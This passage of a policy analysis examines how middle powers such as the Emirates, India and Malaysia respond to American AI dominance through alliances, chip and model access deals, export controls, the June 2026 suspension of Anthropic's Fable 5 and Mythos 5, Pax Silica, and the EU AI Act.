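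Staying with a strong friend is often sensible. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* uses a mathematical model of coalitions whose members distrust each other, and concludes that states generally do better to bandwagon with friends and balance with enemies. In the model, distrust also makes allies contribute more to the common effort, and weaker allies have to commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones. So an ally that worries about American intentions may both stay in the alliance and arm itself more heavily.

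### Why each state watches the others

A state's best choice also depends on what it expects other states to do. Suppose that the AI leader's main rival already opposes it and has a 20 percent chance of stopping it from dominating everyone else. A small state can join the rival's coalition or side with the leader. If it resists, it gets 10 if the coalition wins and loses 5 if the coalition fails. If it sides with the leader, it gets 3 if the leader wins and 2 if the leader does not. Let p be the coalition's chance of winning with this state and q its chance without it. The expected results are

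resisting: 10p − 5(1 − p)

siding: 3(1 − q) + 2q

The state is small, so its support would add only two percentage points to the coalition's chance. That chance would rise from 20 to 22 percent if nobody else joins, and from 58 to 60 percent if nine other states join, most of them larger.

| What the other nine do | Result of resisting | Result of siding with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None resists | −1.7 | 2.8 |
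| All resist | 4.0 | 2.4 |

A state that expects to resist alone should side with the leader. If the others have similar payoffs and expect the same, no coalition forms, and none of them can do better by resisting alone. But if they all expect each other to resist, they all do, and none gains by leaving the coalition. All ten states would be better off resisting, with a payoff of 4.0 each instead of 2.8, but they may never form a coalition. A government that thinks the other nine will either all resist or all side with the leader has to be about 74 percent sure that they will resist before it joins them.

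To tempt the small state out of a firm coalition, the leader would have to raise the reward for siding with it from 3 to nearly 7. If every government expects the others to give in, the leader need not raise the reward at all. It therefore has good reason to sign up a few prominent partners early and in public, much as Qin used separate deals to break up the coalitions against it. The United States has another reason to hurry if, as Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts, the American lead will offer only a narrow and probably shrinking chance to shape how AI spreads.

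A growing lead could break the coalition even if its members trusted each other completely. If the leader's progress cut the full coalition's chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, the small state would get 1.0 from resisting and 2.6 from siding with the leader. With these payoffs, the coalition breaks up once its chance of winning drops below about one half. Ruggiero estimated a model of how countries choose sides in wars and found a similar pull toward the stronger side. As power becomes more unequal, countries on that side become more willing to fight, and wars grow larger.

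The payoffs in this example are invented, and real governments can change their minds or take neither side. But it shows why two groups of similar countries facing the same leader might behave in opposite ways.

### What researchers advise middle powers to do

Most of the advice assumes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts this but argues that middle powers acting together could keep a real choice of technology.

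Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four "sovereign AI" strategies that give a country some control over its AI. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align fully with one AI superpower, pool its resources with similar countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Alignment is quick and brings the best technology at lower cost, but the junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and give up the rival bloc's technology and markets. Chatham House advises countries that align to put the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them, and to keep enough experts at home to be able to leave.

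In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the order, but a contract with Anthropic alone would not have protected them from it.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is attractive because a country controls most of the work itself and benefits no matter who builds the models. But a country that reorganises its hospitals around a foreign model has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it. Leicht and Ball list durable access among the questions that middle powers have yet to answer.

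Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* recommends becoming good at whatever stays scarce when intelligence is abundant, such as building factories, running drug trials and making robots. Leicht treats AI as a multiplier of industrial capacity, which gives a leader in a close race a reason to want industrial allies. If China had 1.8 times the industrial capacity of the United States, the United States alone would need AI that multiplied its capacity 1.8 times as much as China's AI multiplied China's. If Germany, Japan and others added capacity equal to half of America's, the United States and its allies would need only a 1.2-fold advantage.

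The argument is strongest while the race is close and factories are slow to build. AI-run construction could let the United States replace its allies' industries, and Leicht later conceded that the United States would have an incentive to do so. Countries may also sell their bottlenecks too early. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind for more than $500 million as a major strategic loss for Britain.

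An article from the research organisation Forethought predicts that superintelligence will be American by default and recommends that middle powers help the United States beat China in return for frontier models and military technology. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American diplomacy. If the United States refused to share, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.

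Most of the countries with something to sell would struggle to carry out that threat. Taiwan cannot arm China, which claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. Their leverage would also shrink under the plan, because each contribution to the American lead makes the next one less necessary. Forethought's drastic remedies include letting allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal, and designing superintelligence to refuse orders to crush other countries. Forethought admits that Americans might think the second idea insane, because it would permanently hand military power to an AI.

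By June 2026, Leicht had become more worried about middle powers' access to American AI. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded on 19 June, he still preferred to trade with the United States. He advised middle powers to build data centres for American AI companies in exchange for the right to buy any model sold on the American market. This was meant to give the companies a reason to lobby against a cut-off. If that failed, he said, the only sure protection would be a shared frontier model of their own. He estimated that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so two years of negotiations would raise the cost to about $900 billion.

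The likely members of the joint project are the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, which could afford it together. But they would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. Leicht also expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to prefer their own deals with the United States. Each separate deal weakens the joint project for the rest, which is the same coordination problem as before. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

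### Which advice suits which future?

These proposals differ partly because they assume different futures. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, October 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI advances and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much more the leading models can do than cheap or freely available ones. Fast progress with a large gap leads to "Chokepoint World", where the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models. The advice above roughly fits the four combinations of speed and gap as follows.

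| Speed of progress | Gap between best and cheap models | Most useful course for a middle power |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt cheap models widely, as Leicht and Ball suggest, and mix suppliers |
| Fast | Small | The same, but with much faster changes to firms, schools and ministries |
| Slow | Large | Align on written terms, and use the time to build something jointly |
| Fast | Large | Hold a bottleneck the leader needs, and bargain before it can do without it |

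Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. This is good advice for a country that already holds one, like the Netherlands. Other countries would have to predict years ahead what the AI industry will need, and few will do so as well as Taiwan did when it invested in semiconductors.

The two variables are also linked, because faster progress turns the same lag into a larger gap. In June Leicht expected the lag itself to grow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only increase. If so, bottlenecks would at most delay that increase. By late 2026 progress was fast but the gap between released models was still modest, so middle powers had something to gain from adoption and some time left to bargain.

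### The Emirates, India and Malaysia

**The United Arab Emirates** has gone furthest toward the United States. Its main AI company, G42, had close ties with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. G42 agreed under American pressure to remove their equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and its partners. The Emirates agreed to fund matching data centres in the United States. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first large licence for G42, granted that November, covered up to 35,000 chips.

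Chatham House sees Abu Dhabi as having aligned with the United States from a position of strength, because it had money and energy to offer. This looks like bandwagoning for gain, though American protection from Iran mattered too. The choice also brought danger, as when drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

**India** has kept more of its options open. In March 2024 it approved a five-year national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, which subsidises computing power and pays Indian companies to develop models. It also welcomes American investment. In October 2025 Google promised to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI centre in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the AI supply chain.

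India has banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps since a deadly border clash in 2020, but in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) uses India as an example of a country that keeps tolerable relations with China while tying its economy closely to the United States. Leicht thinks this works if the two leaders compete mainly to sell AI, but that India will have to choose a side if they come to treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners.

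**Malaysia** has been pulled toward both China and the United States. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026 and run DeepSeek's model on a national system. American officials objected, and within a day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei and the trade ministry called the project a private venture. In July Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips, which Washington suspected were reaching China. In October it signed a trade agreement that left the American tariff on most of its goods at 19 percent and committed Malaysia to match some American security restrictions on trade with other countries. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind that agreement in February 2026, which weakened Malaysia's reason for accepting that commitment.

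Malaysia comes closest to yielding under pressure, but through tariffs and chip supplies rather than military force. It also kept trading with China and became a partner of the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia. India is moving closer to Washington mainly because of China, so on Walt's theory it is balancing more than bandwagoning. The Emirates made the clearest commitment and had the most to offer in return. None of the three fits Carter's description of a weak state in domestic trouble joining an aggressive neighbour.

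### The pull of Chinese open-weight models

Even governments close to Washington use Chinese models. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of its Southeast Asian language model, after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

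The models appeal to smaller states mostly for practical reasons, since they are free and developers can adapt them to local languages. Leicht foresaw in 2025 that the United States might guard its best models while China spread cheaper ones widely to win customers and friends. A middle power would then have to choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheap access to models some months behind. It could regret choosing the cheaper models if the guarded ones suddenly became essential to its security.

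Downloading a Chinese model does not put a country on China's side, and at first it gives Beijing little leverage. That leverage could grow if ministries come to depend on Chinese updates or engineers. The models also need chips, and the best chips available to most countries are still American.

Free models could nevertheless change the choice in the coordination example. Suppose a neutral state could use them to get a result of 3 whoever won. It would no longer side with the leader when it expected to be alone, because that yields only 2.8, but it would still join a firm coalition for 4.0. If the models became good enough to make neutrality worth more than 4.0, it would leave the coalition too, and the burden of resisting the leader would fall on the states still willing to bear it.

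## How does access to chips and models tie states to an AI leader?

Most countries need chips, rented computing power or hosted models from American companies, and the American government can stop the supply. In June 2026 it banned the supply of two of the most capable models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. An AI leader has little hold over a country that can run a good free model on its own computers, but few countries can do that for everything they want from AI.

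### When access gives a supplier power

The economist Albert Hirschman described the mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany bought so much of their produce that they could not quickly have found other customers. Hirschman argued that the power to interrupt trade gives a state influence, and that this influence grows the more its partner gains from the trade and the harder the trade is to replace. The stronger state may not even need to threaten an interruption.

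Access to AI binds a country in the same way if it is valuable, hard to replace and easy for the supplier to withdraw. Suppose access is worth v a day to a country, the best substitute at hand does a share r of the work, and a full replacement takes T days to arrange. A cut-off then costs the country

v × (1 − r) × T

If a supplier cuts off chips or models worth $1 million a day to a country, and a substitute provides 90 percent of that value until a full replacement is ready 100 days later, the country loses $10 million. If the substitute provides 40 percent and a full replacement takes two years, the country loses $438 million. The supplier also loses revenue and alarms its other customers, so its threat to cut off access is most believable when the customer would suffer far more than it would.

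How quickly losing access harms a country depends on what it has bought. Chips keep working after their maker's government bans further sales. But worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that had kept pace until the ban and could buy no more would have about 55 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had after six months, and about 9 percent after two years. Software also ties chip owners to their supplier. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and they would have to adapt and retest their code to move to Huawei's chips.

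| What the country has | What the supplier can stop | Loss on the first day | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | New deliveries, repairs, software updates | Almost none | About 30% of the compute it would have had |
| Rented cloud computing | The whole service | All of it | Depends on other providers' spare capacity |
| A hosted model | The whole service | All of it | Little worse off if a rival's model is as good |
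| A downloaded open-weight model | Only later versions | None | Has a model that is a year out of date |

Many countries combine different forms of access to chips and models. For example, a ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model in an American company's cloud could lose access to the computers within hours, even though nobody can take away the model.

### From country tiers to separate deals

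On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published what became known as the AI diffusion rule, which tried to set how much American AI each country could have. The rule covered advanced chips and the most capable closed-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private (JD Supra, 2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted certain safety and security measures.

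The rule sorted states into three tiers, an example of tiered access, in which a supplier gives states different rights depending on how much it trusts them.

- **Eighteen close allies**, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
- **About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes**, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- **Everyone else**, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Emirates, had a national allowance equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Small orders did not count toward it, and companies that met American security standards could apply for more.

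A government in the last group could double its allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier. The rule also restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open-weight models.

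In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had protested against it, as had partner governments that disliked their tier. No general replacement followed, and the rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

A published allowance would have limited the United States as well as its customers. Poland might have resented a limit of 50,000 chips, but it would have known how many it could buy. When Washington decides deal by deal, it can ask for something new each time, and a country that wants the next shipment has to stay on good terms with the United States.

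In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. Bundling makes American suppliers harder to replace, since a country that wants to change one part may have to change the others.

The agreements with Gulf states show that control over computing power depends heavily on who operates the chips. The Emirati company G42 will own the chips it may import under its November 2025 licence, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, received a similar licence. But under the preliminary understanding with the Emirates, four-fifths of the chips would go to American companies operating there. Abu Dhabi would supply the land and power, and the American companies would decide who could use the chips. The Emirates would gain some leverage because those companies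 would have billions of dollars of equipment on Emirati territory.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so from April 2026 the company gave them only to selected organisations. At the start of June it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse.

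Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

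CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But an online service rarely knows its users' nationality, so Anthropic could easily have blocked connections from France but not a French student connecting from Boston.

Anthropic says the letter did not explain the danger in detail. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Cyber Security News (2026) traces the government's concern to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers.

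Americans got access back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 pre-approved American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

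Foreign users lost access to the models within hours, and nothing suggests that their governments had any say. Partner countries had recently been given access to Mythos, but this did not protect them because the directive treated British and Chinese officials the same.

The directive also went further than earlier export controls. The Commerce Department has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners remotely use software on its American server but cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The diffusion rule followed similar logic and controlled copies of a model's parameters, whereas the June directive applied to people typing questions into a model.

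Washington could not cut off foreigners' access to the models without cutting off Americans too. That may change if AI companies start checking users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them to consider whether they need such controls. With the controls in place, a future administration could suspend one country's access with little disruption to Americans, which would make its threats to do so more credible.

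### A review process that nobody outside can read

DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then its latest model, to vetted partners. By July, the companies needed official approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their most capable hacking models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC. The White House called participation voluntary.

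In June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. His administration then drew up a framework for reviewing frontier models, but still had not published it in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen the text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

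A foreign government body, such as a Canadian health ministry, cannot check whether the next Claude or GPT will be available to it, or what might disqualify it. It therefore has equally good reasons to avoid offending Washington and to keep a second supplier. VandeHei's report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models suggests that the framework affects releases in practice, whatever its legal status.

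### Pax Silica and the chip rule of November 2026

The United States has also tried to organise its suppliers and customers as a group. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains that India joined in February, began in December 2025 with seven countries. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Its founding declaration is not binding. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, only as a guest.

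The United States and its partners in this group depend on each other. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* observes that the United States needs its partners' minerals, factories and investment, but appears keen to steer them away from "digital sovereignty" in AI. Partners that built their own models would need American ones less.

On 15 November 2026 ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department listed the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agree to protect sensitive technology, including components, materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks and data systems. They also call for stronger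 enforcement of national rules against outside control of either, and propose five working groups.

The text also mentions "mutually beneficial access" to new technology, which is much weaker than a right to buy a particular model for a fixed number of years. Partners have taken on the work of guarding the supply chain without a guarantee that they can use the technology it produces. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) condemned the group as an exclusive small circle.

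Singapore learned on the same day how little membership guarantees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new chip controls, and Singapore was one of the countries they singled out. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.)

The rule was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Under a 2009 advisory opinion, American export law did not cover rented computing power. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the government confirmed in May 2026 guidance (Crowell & Moring, 2026), but they could legally use the same chips in somebody else's data centre in Malaysia.

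Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new terms, which took effect on 19 November.

- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre.
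- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, unless that customer is an American company or has an American parent.

The limit is low. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so 12 million units is about 760 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. A company that ran 760 H100s for three months at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Chinese companies could still rent below the limit at several unconnected sites, but training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

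*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The concern about smuggling is well founded, given estimates of how many chips have reached China illegally. But the restrictions exempt American companies. A Malaysian company that wants to own a cluster must now ask for permission, while an American cloud provider in the same industrial park only needs its supplier to file reports. Malaysian businesses will therefore find it easier to rent from the American provider, and rented computing power is much easier to cut off than chips they own.

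The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model parameters. Singapore and Malaysia, which were in the middle tier in 2025, are now on a list of five named countries.

### What China can withhold

China's open-weight models give it little power over countries that have already downloaded them, but in October 2026 Beijing proposed rules that could give it more control over future models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of 16 October lists 23 AI technologies for export control, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but could still let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports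 would go through a simpler licensing process.

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Until it issues a final list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft favours the kind of access that China could later revoke. If an Indonesian bank has a Chinese model on its own servers, the model will keep running during a dispute between the two governments. If the bank uses the same model through an app, Beijing could have it cut off the same day. The draft may favour hosted models because they are harder to steal, rather than to gain leverage. But even a simple licence for open-source exports would let officials delay or refuse each new release. A country that relies on Chinese models should therefore count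 only on the versions it has stored, since Beijing could withhold future ones.

China has a stronger hold over materials. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets and machinery that chip factories and data centres need. The United States launched Pax Silica partly to reduce dependence on China for these materials.

### Does cutting access deepen dependence or end it?

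A cut-off shows customers how much they need the supplier, which may make them more obedient, but it also gives them a reason to find another one. Older cases suggest that large countries do replace the supplier when a cut-off lasts, though slowly and only partly.

In 1987 the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer because it feared Indian scientists would use it for weapons research. It offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting, which India accepted. The next year India founded a national computing centre, which completed its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. The PARAM 8000 used British processors, so India had replaced some of its dependence on the United States with dependence on Britain.

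China has responded to chip controls more forcefully. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that in September China's internet regulator told the biggest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China.

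Washington nevertheless offered China better chips in January 2026, on the condition that shipments of an approved chip not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States and that buyers screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). American officials were still trying to keep China as a customer, while Chinese officials had shown they would accept worse chips to avoid relying on an American licence. China already had Huawei as a supplier, but Malaysia or Brazil could avoid that reliance only by buying from China.

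The evidence from June 2026 is mixed. Capacity reported that businesses scrambled for alternatives to Fable 5. The nearest substitutes were also American. Anthropic's older models were still running, and the company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the capability at issue. A customer that switched to OpenAI was just as dependent on the US government, which was restricting GPT-5.6 within weeks.

The suspension did not seem to deter governments. On 25 June, with the ban on foreign nationals still in force, the European Union joined Pax Silica, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The suspension may have made governments keener to be included, but the signatures are weak evidence of this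 because diplomats must have prepared most of them before 12 June and the texts required almost nothing of their governments.

Governments' purchases are better evidence than the agreements they sign. But public bodies often take a year or more to turn a plan into a contract, so decisions announced since June mostly reflect what officials thought before the suspension. The budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative.

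To illustrate roughly how a sensible government would choose, suppose a frontier model is worth 100 a day to it. It could pay 300 a year for a standby, such as a stored open-weight model with hardware to run it, or 20,000 a year for a frontier model of its own. The value of each option depends on how well the standby performs.

| | Standby does 80% of the work | Standby does 20% of the work |
|---|---|---|
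| Loss from an 18-day cut-off, no standby | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Loss from an 18-day cut-off, with standby | 360 | 1,440 |
| Loss from a year-long cut-off, with standby | 7,300 | 29,200 |

With the better standby, the government should pay the 300 if it thinks the chance of an 18-day cut-off in a given year is above about 21 percent. It should not build its own model, because that would cost more than even a certain year-long cut-off. With the worse standby, insurance against a short cut-off is worth buying only if the chance is above 83 percent, and building a model is worthwhile if the chance of a year-long cut-off is above 68 percent.

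The figures are invented, and they leave out pride, secrecy and the danger of losing a model mid-war. But they suggest why the June suspension would produce many cheap backups and few national frontier models. In late 2026 the gap between the best released models and the free ones was still modest, so a backup was good value. If the gap widened, backups would help much less, but most governments would still find independence too expensive unless they thought a long cut-off was likely. An AI leader with a large lead could therefore interrupt access occasionally without losing its customers, as long as it restored access soon.

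The leader can also discourage the use of substitutes. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, and Malaysia backed away from its Huawei project after the United States objected that same month. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore with large Chinese customers now have until 17 February to obtain a licence, drop those customers or serve them with non-American chips. If many choose Huawei despite the warning, the new licensing rule will have driven away some of the business it was meant to control.

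## Do regulation and international institutions balance American AI power?

A government that needs American chips and models can still regulate the companies that sell them, vote against Washington at the United Nations or subsidise its own cloud services. Few of these measures harm the United States much, and most have causes other than a wish to balance its power, even though they all look like soft balancing. Europe's attempts to rely less on American cloud companies are the clearest exception.

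### The argument over Iraq

The idea of soft balancing became popular around the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the war, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking one. Turkey's parliament did not approve an American request to invade from Turkish territory.

Paul explains that none of these governments feared being the next target, because several major powers had nuclear weapons and Washington had avoided helping separatists in Russia, China and India. They worried instead that success in Iraq would encourage similar wars. Withholding UN approval was an easy way to resist, and it led many potential allies to withhold troops. Pape warned that if the Bush administration continued its aggressive policies, soft balancing could prepare the way for arms buildups and alliances against the United States,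 but no such buildup or alliance has followed.

In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) objected that allies had always obstructed the United States. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the dollar-based currency system, yet nobody concluded that France had become America's rival. Brooks and Wohlforth would count an action as soft balancing only if a state would not have taken it against a weaker United States, and only if it could make that state safer from American power. The other motives they list are economic gain, security problems closer to home, sincere disagreement with a policy, and votes. For example, Russia sold arms to China mainly to keep its arms factories running, even though the sales shifted military power against the United States.

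Speeches are poor evidence, because a leader with any of these motives may find it useful to talk about resisting American power. Brooks and Wohlforth look instead at what a government is willing to give up to constrain the United States.

Lieber and Alexander argued in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that most countries had no reason to balance against the United States, because American strategy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups. Their argument has become less plausible since an American president claimed an ally's territory.

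Paul et al. (2025) defend the concept of soft balancing by pointing out that soft law and soft power are also imprecise, yet can complement their hard counterparts. That is fair, but it does not help anyone recognise a case of soft balancing. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, give a better defence by describing how Latin American states tried to stop frequent American interventions between 1898 and 1936 by creating international norms against them. American marines had landed in several of these countries, so the motive is clearer than France's in 2003. In 1936 the United States accepted a rule against intervention without the reservations it had attached three years earlier. But it also had its own reasons to stop intervening, because its long occupations of Haiti and Nicaragua had become expensive and unpopular.

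### Three questions to ask of each measure

The dispute suggests a test for soft balancing. In a clear case, governments adopted the measure because of American power in AI, and it raises American costs or makes other countries less dependent on the United States. The measure also would not exist without that power, for example if the leading AI companies were spread evenly around the world.

The third question is a check on the first, because a government can sincerely resent American dominance and still have enough other reasons to act. Based on the evidence below, the main candidates score roughly as follows.

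| Measure | Response to American power? | Effect on American costs or on dependence | Would it exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only partly | Some cost to developers | Almost certainly |
| European cloud rules | Largely | Some legal protection, little technical independence | Only in weaker form |
| Technical standards | Seldom | Small | Yes |
| UN panel and dialogue | Partly | Almost none | Probably |
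| China's proposed AI organisation | Largely | Depends on what China supplies through it | Possibly |
| Shared middle-power models | Largely | Small at present budgets | Only in weaker form |

### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Parliament and the member states later added rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives the law's aims as addressing the risks of AI and positioning Europe to lead globally. The second aim is about influence, but the law applies to France's Mistral as well as to OpenAI. The EU had already regulated chemicals and personal data in a similar way, so it would probably have regulated AI whichever country led in it.

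American dominance may have affected how strict the model rules are. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. If Europe had had more companies like these, the three governments might have succeeded.

Under the Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations generally have to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion a year.

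The best-known delays affect other parts of the law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council had given final approval to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated to October 2026, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. One reason for the delays is that European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies needed.

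Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. The delay mostly helps European hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use AI, so it is weak evidence that the EU has given in to American developers. But it suggests that the EU will not sacrifice much economic growth for its AI rules, and Brooks and Wohlforth look for a willingness to sacrifice.

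The reach of the EU's AI model rules beyond Europe depends on whether developers can comply in Europe alone. After the EU tightened its data protection law in 2018, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used them everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes a dispute over whether AI developers will do the same. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and prepare the extra documents only for Europeans. The other argues that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice affect the model itself, and that a separate European version would cost too much.

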